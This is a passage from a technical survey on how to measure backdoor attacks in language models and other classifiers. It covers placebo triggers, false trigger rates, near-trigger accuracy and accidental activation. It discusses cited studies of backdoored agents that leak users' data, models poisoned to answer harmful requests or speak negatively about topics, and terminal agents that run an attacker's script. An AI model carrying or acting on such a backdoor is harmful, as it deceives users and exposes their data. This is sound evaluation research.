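ASR counts all four rows as successes. ASRD removes the second and third but keeps the fourth, where adding the trigger made no difference.

### Corrections that use only the poisoned model

Training a reference model is expensive, and impossible for someone who has only a downloaded model, so some evaluations correct the ASR in other ways. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only inputs that the poisoned model classified correctly before the trigger was added. This removes the last two rows of the table but leaves the second, so "superb" would still count as a successful trigger on a model without a backdoor.

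For an ordinary trigger, this correction has another drawback. A working backdoor makes the model misclassify negative reviews that already contain the trigger word, so the correction drops them from the test. The ASR would then come almost entirely from reviews that didn't contain the word before the evaluator inserted it. Two poisoned models may also classify different reviews correctly, so their corrected ASRs can cover different inputs.

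A similar shortcut is to run the poisoned model on the same prompts without the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for harmful requests and finds a target rate of 18%, against 89% with the trigger. It attributes the 18% to the model's tendency to comply even without poisoning, but confirming that would require testing an unpoisoned model.

Dataset owners use a more formal version of this comparison. An owner can plant a backdoor in a published dataset as a watermark, then test whether someone else's model responds to the trigger, which would suggest that the model was trained on the data. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022) takes random non-target images and uses a paired t-test to compare the model's probability for the target label with and without the trigger. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023)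 uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences instead of averaging them, and requires the probability to rise by more than a chosen margin.

If a trigger raises a review's probability of being positive from 10% to 45%, the label stays negative and the ASR doesn't change, but the paired test detects a large shift because it compares probabilities. However, "superb" would pass either test even on an unpoisoned model. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) therefore adds two controls. One puts the trigger into inputs for a model without the watermark, which serves as a reference model. The other gives the watermarked model a different trigger from the one used in training.

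### The placebo word

That second control works like a placebo in a drug trial. For a trigger word, the placebo is another word that the attacker didn't poison, inserted into the same inputs at the same positions. Chen and colleagues' wrong-key test applies the same idea with a different pair of glasses.

A placebo can expose something that a reference model can't. Suppose we have 500 negative reviews and two poisoned models, A and B.

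| Inserted word | Reference model (%) | Poisoned model A (%) | Poisoned model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 9 | 85 | 85 |
| Placebo | 8 | 10 | 62 |

Both poisoned models have an ASRD of 76 points, but model A responds to the trigger word itself, while model B gives the target label to most reviews with any similar word inserted. Model B has probably learned to respond to a word that doesn't fit its sentence. The effect specific to the trigger word is the trigger's gain minus the gain from a similar word, the placebo. This is (85 − 9) − (10 − 8) = 74 points for model A and (85 − 9) − (62 − 8) = 22 points for model B.

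This would directly test the explanation suggested earlier for Li and colleagues' "director" results, that BERT was relying on how badly the inserted word fitted its sentence. If that explanation is right, inserting another noun in the same way should also have raised the rate.

The placebo should match the trigger in everything except the poison. It should be the same part of speech and appear in about as many clean training examples, with about the same share of target labels. If the trigger is "director", which appears in 10% of reviews, half of them positive, then "superb" would be a poor placebo because of its sentiment, and "xylophone" because of its rarity. A close synonym would also be a poor choice, since the backdoor may respond to it. When Raghuram and colleagues changed "honest" to "truthful" in "Give your honest opinion.", the ASR on SST-2 fell only from 100% to 99.67%.

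One placebo may be unusual by chance, so it is better to choose several before looking at any results. With 19 placebos, a trigger no different from them would have only a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest rate. The evaluator should report every word's rate, because a high rate for even one placebo may show that the backdoor responds to more than the intended trigger.

Raghuram and colleagues came close to this test while designing a defence. They ranked words by how much more common they were in the positive fine-tuning reviews than in the negative ones, then inserted the top candidates into the negative reviews. Among the top ten, the real trigger, "seriously", flipped far more reviews to positive than any other word. The other words are a demanding comparison because even an unpoisoned model might link them to positive reviews. But the model had already seen these negative reviews in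 training, and an unpoisoned model almost never mislabels reviews it was trained on. A word's ordinary association with positive reviews would probably have more effect on new reviews.

A placebo for computer code must also keep the program's layout, because deleting an inserted statement shortens the input and shifts everything after it, which alone could change a model's output. Lee and colleagues replace such a statement with the same number of blank placeholder tokens, and a renamed function's name with a harmless one. They do this to choose which examples to poison, but the same replacements would work in an evaluation. Placeholders are a weaker placebo than real code, though, because finished programs never contain them and the model may react to them.

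## Counting activations that the attacker did not intend

Attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on inputs to which someone has deliberately added the trigger. But a backdoor can also fire on inputs from people who don't know it exists. Those users get wrong or harmful answers, and each strange output is also a risk to the attacker because it might lead a user to discover the backdoor.

Papers often use one name for three different events. Suppose the trigger for a film-review classifier is the words "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" appearing in the same review.

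- Activation without the trigger: the model gives the target output for a review that contains none of the three words.
- Near-trigger activation: the review contains part of the trigger or something similar, such as "friends" and "weekend" but not "cinema".
- Accidental activation: the review contains all three words because the reviewer really did go to the cinema with friends at the weekend. The backdoor works exactly as designed, but no attacker was involved.

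The term "false trigger rate" (FTR) has more than one meaning. It was introduced in a 2021 paper as a measure of near-trigger activation, but De Muri and colleagues use it in their distillation experiments to measure activation without the trigger. Neither version counts accidental activation, because both require the full trigger to be absent.

### Fragments of a trigger sentence

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, define the FTR of a "signal" $S$, which is any word or phrase other than the trigger itself. Writing $x+S$ for the input $x$ with the signal inserted,

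$$\text{FTR}(S)=\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D : y\neq y_t \text{ and } f(x+S)=y_t\}}{\#\{(x,y)\in D : y\neq y_t\}}.$$

This is the ASR formula with $S$ in place of the trigger. Strictly, the rate should cover only inputs that already contain $S$, but test sets may have very few of these, so Yang and colleagues insert $S$ into every non-target input. The FTR of the trigger is then the average over $k$ of its fragments that people might plausibly write:

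$$\text{FTR}(\text{trigger})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{FTR}(S_i).$$

They tested this on a BERT classifier trained on IMDb film reviews. The trigger was a sentence from Dai and Chen's attack, "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Few reviewers would write that whole sentence, but many might write part of it. The table shows how often each model gave the target label to non-target reviews after the text was inserted.

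| Inserted text | Unpoisoned model (%) | Poisoned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The full trigger sentence | 6.21 | 95.97 |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90 | 94.41 |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70 | 92.65 |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77 | 39.59 |

The unpoisoned model's rates are close to its ordinary error rate of 6.54%, so the inserted text has little effect without the poison. Subtracting those rates leaves 87.5 points for the fragment about friends and 89.8 for the full trigger, so the fragment, with eight of the trigger's fourteen words, works almost as well as the whole sentence.

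To explain this, Yang and colleagues looked at the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each word. The poisoned model concentrated these weights on the trigger sentence, and a fragment of that sentence still received a large share. They suggest that the backdoor activates once enough of the trigger's words appear.

The number of words in a fragment doesn't explain the rates in the table, though. The weakest fragment is the longest, at nine words, while the one about last weekend has only seven. Some words evidently matter more than others. All three fragments begin with the same five words, so those words alone can't explain the two high rates. Testing each phrase separately would show which ones the model relies on.

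The average FTR depends on which fragments the evaluator picks. It is 75.55% for the three in the table, but 63.85% for the five that Yang and colleagues used in their main results. They report that five are enough for a reliable estimate because adding more changes the average little. However, a stable average may still be a poor estimate of how many users would be affected.

A plain average wrongly treats every fragment as equally common. Suppose that among 100,000 negative reviews, 10 contain the fragment about friends and 100 contain the one about a nearby cinema. At the rates in the table, the first would produce about 9 wrong labels and the second about 40, even though the second fragment's FTR is less than half as high. An evaluator who has frequency estimates should weight each fragment by how often people write it, and also subtract the reference model's rate.

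The same kind of trigger was imprecise on every dataset tested. Average FTR was 55.23% on Amazon reviews, 72.02% on Yelp reviews, and 88.00% and 99.23% on two collections of toxic posts. In three tests with further training on clean data, average FTR was still between 48.62% and 88.09%.

### Why clean accuracy missed the fragments

The poisoned IMDb model had a clean accuracy (CA) of 93.41%, compared with 93.46% for the unpoisoned model, a difference of about a dozen reviews on a test set of 25,000.

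A fragment that few test reviews contain has little effect on CA, as with the 1% word earlier. If a fragment raises the error rate on negative reviews that contain it by 87.5 points, and nothing else changes, just 14 such reviews would account for the entire drop in CA. The small drop is therefore compatible with a backdoor that fires on nearly every such review, provided there are few of them. FTR measures the error rate when the fragment is present, however rare the fragment is.

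Yang and colleagues also point out that a test set can't exactly match what people actually write, so the same model could make many more mistakes where the phrase is more common than in the test set.

### Words that look odd and words that people use

A rare string like "cf" would avoid these unintended activations, but it looks out of place. Yang and colleagues propose measuring how much a trigger stands out by its detection success rate (DSR), the share of triggered inputs in which a simple filter finds the trigger.

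The filter deletes each word of a text in turn and uses a language model to calculate the perplexity of what remains, which is lower when the text is easier to predict. Deleting a word that doesn't belong should therefore lower perplexity sharply. The filter marks the 10% of words whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity. It counts as successful if it marks the trigger word or, for a trigger sentence, more than half of the sentence's words.

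The table gives the range over five datasets for three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | ASR (%) | Average FTR (%) | DSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 96.33–99.98 | Not reported | 69.60–99.96 |
| An everyday sentence | 95.97–99.98 | 55.23–99.23 | 0.00–1.16 |
| Three words that must appear together | 95.66–99.98 | 4.11–10.27 | 0.09–6.68 |

All three kinds of trigger have high ASRs. A rare word is easy to notice, while an everyday sentence blends in but shares parts with innocent text, which can then activate the backdoor by accident. An ordinary word inserted at random can have both problems. Yang and colleagues show mathematically that deleting it should also lower the text's perplexity, because it interrupts a natural phrase. The word is also common in innocent text.

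The DSR results need some caution. The filter marks a tenth of the words in every text, including clean ones, so it would find a randomly chosen word 10% of the time. The rule for sentences is much harder to satisfy, because the filter must mark more than half of the sentence's words. An average post in the Twitter dataset has 17 words. If the attacker adds a ten-word sentence, the filter marks only about three of the 27 words, too few to meet this rule. The DSR of 0.00% on Twitter is therefore mostly a result of the counting rule, and is weak evidence that the sentence looks natural.

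Yang and colleagues designed the three-word trigger in the last row. They included training examples that contained only some of the trigger words and kept their correct labels, so the model learned to respond only when all three were present. On IMDb the average FTR fell to 8.35%, not far above the roughly 6% expected from an unpoisoned model.

This removes most near-trigger activation but does not prevent accidental activation. The trigger words on IMDb were "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and the backdoor fired whenever all three appeared, in any sentence. Yang and colleagues tried four different sentences, including "My friends and me watched it at a cinema last weekend", and each had an ASR between 95.66% and 95.80%. They present this as an advantage, because the attacker can vary the wording. But a reviewer could easily write such a sentence without knowing about the backdoor. The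 FTR of 8.35% does not count these activations, because it excludes every review with the full trigger.

### Near-trigger accuracy

Later papers measure unintended activation in different ways. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports near-trigger accuracy (NTA), which is how often the model behaves normally on inputs with a similar-looking but different trigger. A higher NTA means a more precise backdoor. The trigger in these experiments was a sequence of three Latin-looking words that ordinary users would almost never type, so accidental activation was not a concern.

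One of the models was a version of Llama 3.1 trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It was meant to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. It answered 96% of triggered requests, and its NTA was 93%, so a similar phrase set off the backdoor about 7% of the time. Its "clean accuracy" was 100%, meaning that it refused every harmful request without the trigger. This figure measures whether the backdoor activates without the trigger, not whether the model gives correct answers.

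One of the two measures can also change without the other. In the paper's English-to-German experiments, poisoning left this version of clean accuracy unchanged but lowered NTA somewhat. Further training on clean data quickly brought NTA back up, while ASR declined slowly. The paper notes that this could help an attacker who poisons data early in training, since the later clean data makes the backdoor more precise and so harder to detect.

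An NTA figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the near-triggers were to the real trigger. Changing one word of a nonsense phrase is a different test from changing one letter. For an ordinary trigger, the natural near-triggers are synonyms and other forms of the word, and the results can be very poor. For example, swapping "honest" for "truthful" in Raghuram and colleagues' trigger gives an NTA of only 0.33%. It is best to test several near-triggers and report each result, from the closest to the most distant.

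### False positives when the trigger is a mismatch

A trigger can also be a relationship between two parts of an input. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer questions about pictures. The trigger is a mismatch between the question and the picture, such as a question about a red curtain when the curtain in the picture is white. The word "red" should not activate the backdoor if the picture shows something red.

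To check this, they gave the poisoned models questions that mentioned the same kinds of colours and objects but matched the picture. The false-positive ASR is the share of these questions that got the target output. It measures a form of near-trigger activation, because the questions contain the same kinds of words without the mismatch between question and picture.

The tests covered four models and two datasets, with the mismatch introduced through either the text or the picture, giving 16 results for each kind of trigger. For object triggers, the false-positive ASR was under 0.5% in 14 of the 16 results and never above 1.11%. For colour triggers, it was 2% or higher in half the results and reached 6.80%. The unpoisoned models never gave the target output, so these rates are entirely due to the poisoning.

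The model with the 6.80% rate also became less accurate on matched questions about colour, falling from 62.20% to 57.80%. This drop did not show up in its accuracy on the general test set. Even with 5% poison instead of 2%, general accuracy was 66.80%, compared with 66.90% for the unpoisoned model.

The false-positive rate isn't directly comparable with the paper's main ASR. For the main ASR, Zhong and colleagues tried several mismatches per question where they could, and counted the attack as successful if at least one worked. In the false-positive test, the model had only one chance per question. Comparing the two rates, like comparing Pass@32 with Pass@1, makes the backdoor look more precise than it is. The paper's stricter ASR, which counts every attempt separately, would be a fairer comparison.

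Users could also activate this backdoor by accident. A colour-blind user might ask about a green bus when the bus is red, or a child might call another make of tablet an iPad. Zhong and colleagues list mistakes like these among the situations in which the backdoor might fire. The false-positive test doesn't cover them because all its questions match their pictures, so measuring these accidental activations would require a collection of users' genuine mistakes.

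### Longer triggers in an agent

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, measured how unintended activation changes with the number of words in the trigger. They studied agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search. The target output was a pair of tool calls that read a user's stored details and sent them to the attacker. Each trigger was a set of one to five ordinary words from a specialist subject, such as "memory" and "care" for people looking after relatives with Alzheimer's disease. The words could appear anywhere in the request.

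Three models were each tested on 1,000 triggered requests in each of three subjects, and on 5,000 general requests from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the range of results across models and, for ASR, across subjects as well.

| Words in the trigger | ASR (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6 | 0.8–1.2 |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4 | 0.2–0.3 |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6 | 0.1 |
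| 5 | 97.9–98.8 | 0.1 |

Longer triggers did better on both measures, but most of the fall in false positives came from adding the second word. A rate of 0.3% is about 15 of the 5,000 requests and 0.1% is about five, which is weak evidence of any difference between triggers of three, four and five words.

General requests are also a favourable test for this backdoor, because Zhang and Pei chose trigger words at least ten times as common in text on the specialist subject as in general web text. Few people outside these groups would mention "donepezil", a drug for Alzheimer's disease and one of the single-word triggers. The false-positive rate therefore mostly measures activation without the full trigger. It doesn't measure how often the backdoor would fire for caregivers, the people most likely to download a model advertised as a specialist in their subject.

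Whether those activations count as unintended depends on the attacker's aim. Zhang and Pei's attacker wants to steal data from caregivers, so a caregiver who innocently mentions donepezil is an intended victim. If the attacker planned to send the trigger themselves, the caregiver's request would activate the backdoor by accident. Evaluators need to state whose requests the backdoor is meant to affect before they can count unintended activations.

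### What a small rate means in use

A backdoor with an ASR of 96% and a false activation rate of 0.3% can have many more unintended activations than intended ones, because the two rates apply to very different numbers of requests. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, and an attacker deliberately puts the trigger in one of them. The expected number of intended activations is 0.96, while the other 99,999 requests produce about 300 unintended ones.

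In general, let $\pi$ be the share of requests that carry an intended trigger, $a$ the ASR, and $\phi$ the false activation rate on all other requests. Then

$$\frac{\text{unintended activations}}{\text{intended activations}}=\frac{(1-\pi)\,\phi}{\pi\,a}.$$

In this example the exact ratio is about 312, so the attacker deliberately triggered only about 0.3% of activations. Raising the ASR to 100% would lower the ratio only to 300. Cutting the false activation rate to 0.1%, Zhang and Pei's figure for five-word triggers, would lower it to about 104.

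The two kinds of activation would be equally common if the false activation rate were about 0.001%, or one request in 104,000. A test on 5,000 clean requests cannot establish a rate that low. Even with no activations, the rule of $3/n$ would only put the rate below 0.06%, or 60 unintended activations per 100,000 requests. Establishing it would take more than 300,000 clean requests without a single activation.

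The result depends heavily on how often the intended trigger appears. If 1% of requests carried it, as might happen in a tool for a specialist group, there would be 960 intended activations and 297 unintended ones, and the same backdoor would look fairly precise. To predict the ratio of intended to unintended activations, an evaluator therefore needs ASR, the false activation rate, and an estimate of the share of requests that would carry an intended trigger.

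### How often people use the trigger innocently

The 0.3% in this calculation comes from requests that seldom contain the full trigger. A common word adds accidental activations on top. If a share $p$ of innocent requests contains the trigger, and the backdoor fires on a share $a_n$ of those, the total rate of unintended activation is

$$p\,a_n+(1-p)\,\phi.$$

The word counts in *The Model Plants the Trigger* give realistic values for $p$. The table uses the paper's figures for English conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The backdoor's assumed activation rates are 96% for conversation rounds that contain the word and 0.3% for those that don't.

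| Trigger word | Rounds containing it, per 100,000 | Accidental activations | Activations without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "petrichor" | 4 | 4 | 300 |
| "dormant" | 193 | 185 | 299 |
| "python" | 3,944 | 3,786 | 288 |
| "explain" | 5,270 | 5,059 | 284 |
| "the" | 93,155 | 89,429 | 21 |

Accidental activation hardly matters for "petrichor", and it would usually matter even less for a string like "cf". For "explain", it accounts for about 95% of all unintended activations. Accidental activations and activations without the trigger word are equally common when the word appears in about 0.31% of rounds, or one in 320. That frequency is lower for a more precise backdoor. If the backdoor activated in only 0.01% of rounds without the word, the two would be equally common when the word appeared in about one round in 9,600, and accidental activations would be far more common even for "dormant".

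The paper chose "dormant" as its trigger partly for its low frequency. The word's share ranged from 0.02% to 0.19% across three collections of conversations, so the expected number of accidental activations varies almost tenfold depending on the users. The frequency in one dataset is therefore a poor basis for calling a word rare.

A common trigger can also make a backdoor fire on far more inputs than these sums suggest. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* that a backdoor with the trigger word "here" fired on clean inputs almost as often as on triggered ones.

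The table's figures are rough. A round probably includes the model's reply as well as the user's message, so each word would appear in fewer user messages than rounds. In a classifier, an accidental activation is also harmless if the input's true label is already the target. The least certain assumption is the 96%, because it comes from triggered test requests rather than natural uses of the word. But even if the backdoor fired at a tenth of that rate on natural uses of "explain", there would still be about 506 accidental activations per 100,000 rounds, compared with 284 from all the rounds without the word.

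## Testing the trigger where it occurs naturally

Evaluators normally measure attack success rate (ASR) on inputs into which they have inserted the trigger. When the trigger is an ordinary word, users also write it naturally in their own sentences, and the backdoor may fire on those sentences much less often, or more often, than on the evaluators' inputs.

The usual definition doesn't account for this difference. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes the attacker's aim as getting the target label for any test text that contains the trigger. It measures ASR by injecting the trigger into clean texts from other classes. This is a fair test of the aim for "cf", which no text contains until someone inserts it, but with "director" it leaves out every review that already mentions the director.

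### How an inserted word differs from a natural one

Suppose the trigger is "director" and the target label is "positive". A program that inserts the word at random might produce "the plot makes no director sense". A disappointed reviewer would write "the director has no idea how to end a scene". The trigger appears in a different position in each sentence, with different words around it.

The earlier results for "director" and from *BadNL* suggested that a model may learn to respond to a word that doesn't fit its sentence. The same program usually makes both the poisoned training examples and the triggered test inputs, so the word is out of place in the test inputs too, but not in the reviewer's sentence.

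Reviews that naturally contain the trigger also differ in topic from those where it is inserted. Reviews that mention the director tend to discuss how the film was made, while an inserted "director" appears in all kinds of reviews. The true labels differ most when the trigger word carries an opinion. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 500 reviews containing "superb" were negative, and those 20 probably said things like "a superb cast, wasted". Inserting "superb" into hundreds of ordinary negative reviews creates texts that hardly anyone writes.

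Testing with an inserted trigger can also understate the risk. If the poisoned examples use the trigger in normal sentences, the model may respond more reliably to natural uses than to a word inserted at random.

### Why researchers insert the trigger anyway

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the false trigger rate with inserted phrases instead of natural ones.

A test set may contain very few natural examples of the trigger, though this problem shrinks as the trigger becomes more common. To measure a rate near 50% to within 10 points, an evaluator needs about 96 negative reviews that contain the trigger word. If the word appears in 1% of reviews, and half of those are negative, the evaluator has to search about 19,200 reviews. If it appears in 40%, about 480 are enough.

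Their other reason for inserting phrases is to compare them fairly. Different phrases occur naturally in different inputs, so if one phrase has a higher rate than another, the inputs may be the cause. Inserting both phrases into the same inputs removes that difference, which is a good argument for insertion when the aim is to compare phrases. An evaluator who uses natural examples can partly correct for the difference in inputs by running the reference model on each group and subtracting its rate.

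The reply to both reasons is that insertion measures a different population. The inserted rate measures how often an attacker can expect to succeed after adding the word to a text of their choice. Yang and colleagues meant their metric to describe people who write the word for their own purposes, and the inserted rate doesn't measure what happens to them. An evaluation should therefore report both the inserted rate and the rate on texts where the word occurs naturally, with the number of inputs and the reference model's rate beside each.

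If the two rates disagree, one more test can help explain why. Take the negative reviews that naturally contain "director", replace the word with "filmmaker", and then insert "director" at random. Suppose the poisoned model's rate is 93% for insertion into reviews without the word, 88% for these altered reviews and 35% for the natural ones. Then 5 points of the 58-point gap come from the kind of review, and the other 53 come from how the word sits in its sentence. (This assumes that "filmmaker" doesn't set off the backdoor, which is easy to check.)

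*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) puts trigger words into background text that is relevant to the task, where changing them doesn't change what the user wants. A language model supplies 8 to 15 synonyms in the same grammatical form, and another check covers whether the rewritten prompt reads naturally. The resulting pairs of prompts keep everything but the trigger words constant, as Yang and colleagues wanted, without the clumsy placement. But the prompts are still constructed, and a trigger word may have less influence in background text than in the request itself.

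### File paths in a terminal agent

The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues give the most striking results for a trigger that users supply themselves, in this case file paths containing "anthropic". The table compares these paths with the string of rare punctuation marks. It shows ASR at the end of training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

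| Model size (parameters) | File path, Pass@32 (%) | Rare string, Pass@32 (%) | File path, Pass@1 (%) | Rare string, Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 10.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 50.9 | 1.8 |

For the two larger models, the worst run with the file path beat the best run with the rare string. For the smallest model, the runs overlap, so the evidence of a difference is weak. In the largest model, the path is about nine times as effective as the string by Pass@32, the headline measure, but about 28 times as effective by Pass@1.

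All the paths in this test were new to the models. The largest model's Pass@1 was about the same on these paths (50.9%) as on paths from the poisoned documents (50.0%), and its Pass@32 was also similar on the two sets.

The gap has been shown only at this amount of poison. In single runs with 250 or 2,500 poisoned documents, the path trigger had a final ASR of 0.0% at every size tested. Hu and colleagues tested both triggers under the same conditions in three of these settings, and neither trigger's ASR exceeded 0.1%.

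### Is the ordinary trigger really stronger?

The experiment can't show that ordinary triggers work better than rare ones, because the path test consists of setup requests, which Hu and colleagues screened out of the rare-string test.

The table sets out what they tested on the largest model, using Pass@32.

| Text in the request | Setup requests | Other terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Path containing "anthropic" | 92.7% | Not tested |
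| Rare string | Not tested | 10.5% |
| Neither | Not tested | 0.0% for path models, at most 1.0% for rare-string models |

The 10.5% and 92.7% results differ in both trigger and task, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from each. Some of it may well come from the trigger, because the path is part of what the request is about, whereas the string is an irrelevant fragment that the model can ignore.

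The unpoisoned models scored zero on both sets of requests because the command has to include the attacker's web address, which was not in their training data. The zeros therefore show that the poison was necessary, but not that the two sets were equally likely to elicit a command that downloads and runs a script. Counting how often an unpoisoned model answers each set with any such command would be more informative.

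Rarity is a doubtful explanation for another reason. The paths are "ordinary" in that they could appear on a particular company's computers, but paths containing "anthropic" are probably scarce in general web text. Hu and colleagues don't report how many clean training documents contained one. A language model generated the requests and all the paths were invented, so even this test used simulated natural text.

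### What the zero false-positive rate leaves out

Hu and colleagues report that, after the later stages of training, poisoned models wrote the attacker's command in 0.0% of outputs on clean prompts, which were the 300 standard requests for terminal commands. The only other prompts without the trigger were the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed.

Neither test uses requests that resemble the path trigger but lack it. Hu and colleagues scored each poisoned model only on the tasks for its own trigger and the 300 standard requests. They therefore didn't test the path models on setup requests without an "anthropic" path, including ones with another company's name in the path or with "anthropic" elsewhere, such as in the name of a software package. A model that generalises to 982 new paths might also generalise to paths without the name, so the success on unseen paths makes these omissions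 more important.

An evaluator could run the missing control without further training by replacing "anthropic" in each path of the 995 setup requests with a different name and running the same models again. If the largest model still wrote the command for 80% of the requests, the working trigger would be something like "a setup request with a path", and ordinary users would set it off constantly. If the rate fell to zero, the name would be essential, and the 0.0% would be much stronger evidence of a precise backdoor. Putting "anthropic" paths into the other terminal tasks would fill another gap in the table and allow a fair comparison with the rare string.

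### Topics as triggers

When the trigger is a topic, an evaluator can't insert it into existing requests. No program can turn a request for a soup recipe into one about Joe Biden without changing anything else. The evaluator has to write separate requests about the topic, so the trigger always occurs in natural text.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, designed test sets for triggers that occur naturally in requests. They poisoned Alpaca, a small chat model, so that it would speak negatively about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion. For each topic, they collected 200 new requests and measured the share of negative answers. They checked the model's overall quality with 218 general instructions. They also wrote 200 "contrast instructions" for each contrast topic, which ask for the same kinds of answer about a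 different topic.

The contrast instructions serve the same purpose as a placebo word. A model that had become negative about all politicians would score as well on the Biden requests as one that had become negative only about Biden, and general instructions might not reveal the difference because few of them concern politicians.

| Topic | Unpoisoned model, negative answers (%) | Extra clean examples on the topic (%) | Poisoned model (%) | Teacher told to be negative (%) |
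|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 0.5 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 4.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 8.5 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

The second column of results comes from a model trained on the same added requests with normal answers. It rules out the possibility that training on more text about a topic is enough to make the model negative. The last column comes from the larger model that wrote the poisoned answers, with the instruction to be subtly negative in its prompt, and gives a practical ceiling. For Biden, the backdoor was as effective as instructing the larger model directly, even though its ASR of 44.5% is far below the 95% and above that is common for classifiers.

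The topic requests also showed a drop in answer quality that barely appeared with general instructions. A judge model rated answers to general instructions at 5.1 out of 10 before the Biden attack and 5.0 after it. For answers about Biden, the rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3.

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared topic triggers with inserted words such as "honestly" and "truck", using the same topics and test requests for both. A judge scored how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1, and an unpoisoned Llama 2 model averaged 0.13 on every topic. They conclude that topic triggers are generally better at making a model's answers negative.

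Das and colleagues' results only weakly support a difference between the types of trigger. In the simpler version of each attack, the two methods that used inserted words averaged 0.21 and 0.22. Yan and colleagues' topic attack averaged 0.37, but it was the only one that trained on answers from GPT-4, and Das and colleagues suggest that this is why it scored higher. A topic attack that trained on Llama's own answers in the ordinary way averaged 0.21, no better than the inserted words.

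The remaining topic attack averaged 0.29, raised by a score of 0.61 on Biden, the highest in the comparison. But that model's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 0.46 to 0.21, which is worse than guessing. Its negativity may therefore have been part of a general breakdown in its performance.

Positive bias was hard to measure because the unpoisoned model's negativity score was only 0.13. No attack could lower it by more than that, and the best result was 0.10. A small change is therefore poor evidence that the backdoor failed.

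MMLU was also the study's only measure of normal behaviour, and a multiple-choice test can't detect a change in tone. This matters most for the runs in which every training example was poisoned, because the added training included no normal answers on other subjects and the models could have become negative about everything. Contrast instructions would help detect this. For the inserted words, the evaluator would also need to ask the same questions about Biden without "honestly" or "truck", since the topic alone might produce a negative answer.

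### Objects that people wear

Face recognition offers a direct comparison between inserted and real triggers. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and earrings. The backdoor was meant to identify anyone wearing the object as a chosen person. With 25% of the training photographs poisoned, one type of model had an ASR of at least 98% for six of the objects, but only 69% for earrings. (These rates seem to include photographs of the chosen person, because models without a backdoor scored 10% with ten people. Leaving them out would lower 69% to about 66%.)

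Earrings were a weak trigger because of where they are worn. When Wenger and colleagues used image editing to move the earrings to the middle of the face and retrained the model, ASR rose to 99%. Moving sunglasses to the neck lowered their ASR from 99% to 81%, and moving a bandana there lowered its ASR from 98% to 72%. Face-recognition models rely mostly on the centre of the face, so an object elsewhere has less influence. An evaluator who pasted every object onto the nose would have greatly overestimated how well earrings work as a trigger when worn normally.

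They then poisoned the training data with pasted sunglasses or bandanas and tested the models on photographs with pasted objects and photographs of people wearing real ones. ASR was similar on both, so pasted objects were a good substitute for real ones here, probably because the pasted sunglasses sat where sunglasses normally sit. A word inserted at a random point in a review lacks this natural placement. Another limitation is that the volunteers wore the objects because researchers asked them to, though a small test on video from a new setting still gave an ASR of 95% for the bandana.

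A backdoor with a high ASR on real trigger objects may also respond to other objects. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 everyday accessories, such as hats, scarves and headbands. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more precise, firing on about 20% of photographs with other accessories. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it. Clean accuracy was 100% for both backdoors because the clean test photographs didn't include these accessories.

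The difference came from the clean training data. Three of the ten volunteers normally wore glasses, so the model had seen correctly labelled photographs of people with something similar on their faces. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time, and the average rate for the 26 accessories rose above 50%. Adding correctly labelled photographs of five other bandanas greatly reduced the bandana backdoor's false activations but did not eliminate them. How often similar objects set off a backdoor can therefore vary greatly between datasets even when the trigger is the same, so an evaluation should report which similar objects the clean training data contained.

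## Telling a planted trigger from a feature learned from clean data

If inserting a word pushes a model towards the target label, the model may have learned that response from poisoned or clean data. Anyone who can train a reference model can tell which by comparing the two models' attack success rates (ASRs). An auditor who has only a suspicious training set or only a downloaded model can't make that comparison, and when the trigger is an ordinary feature, the two cases may look exactly alike.

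### The indistinguishability argument

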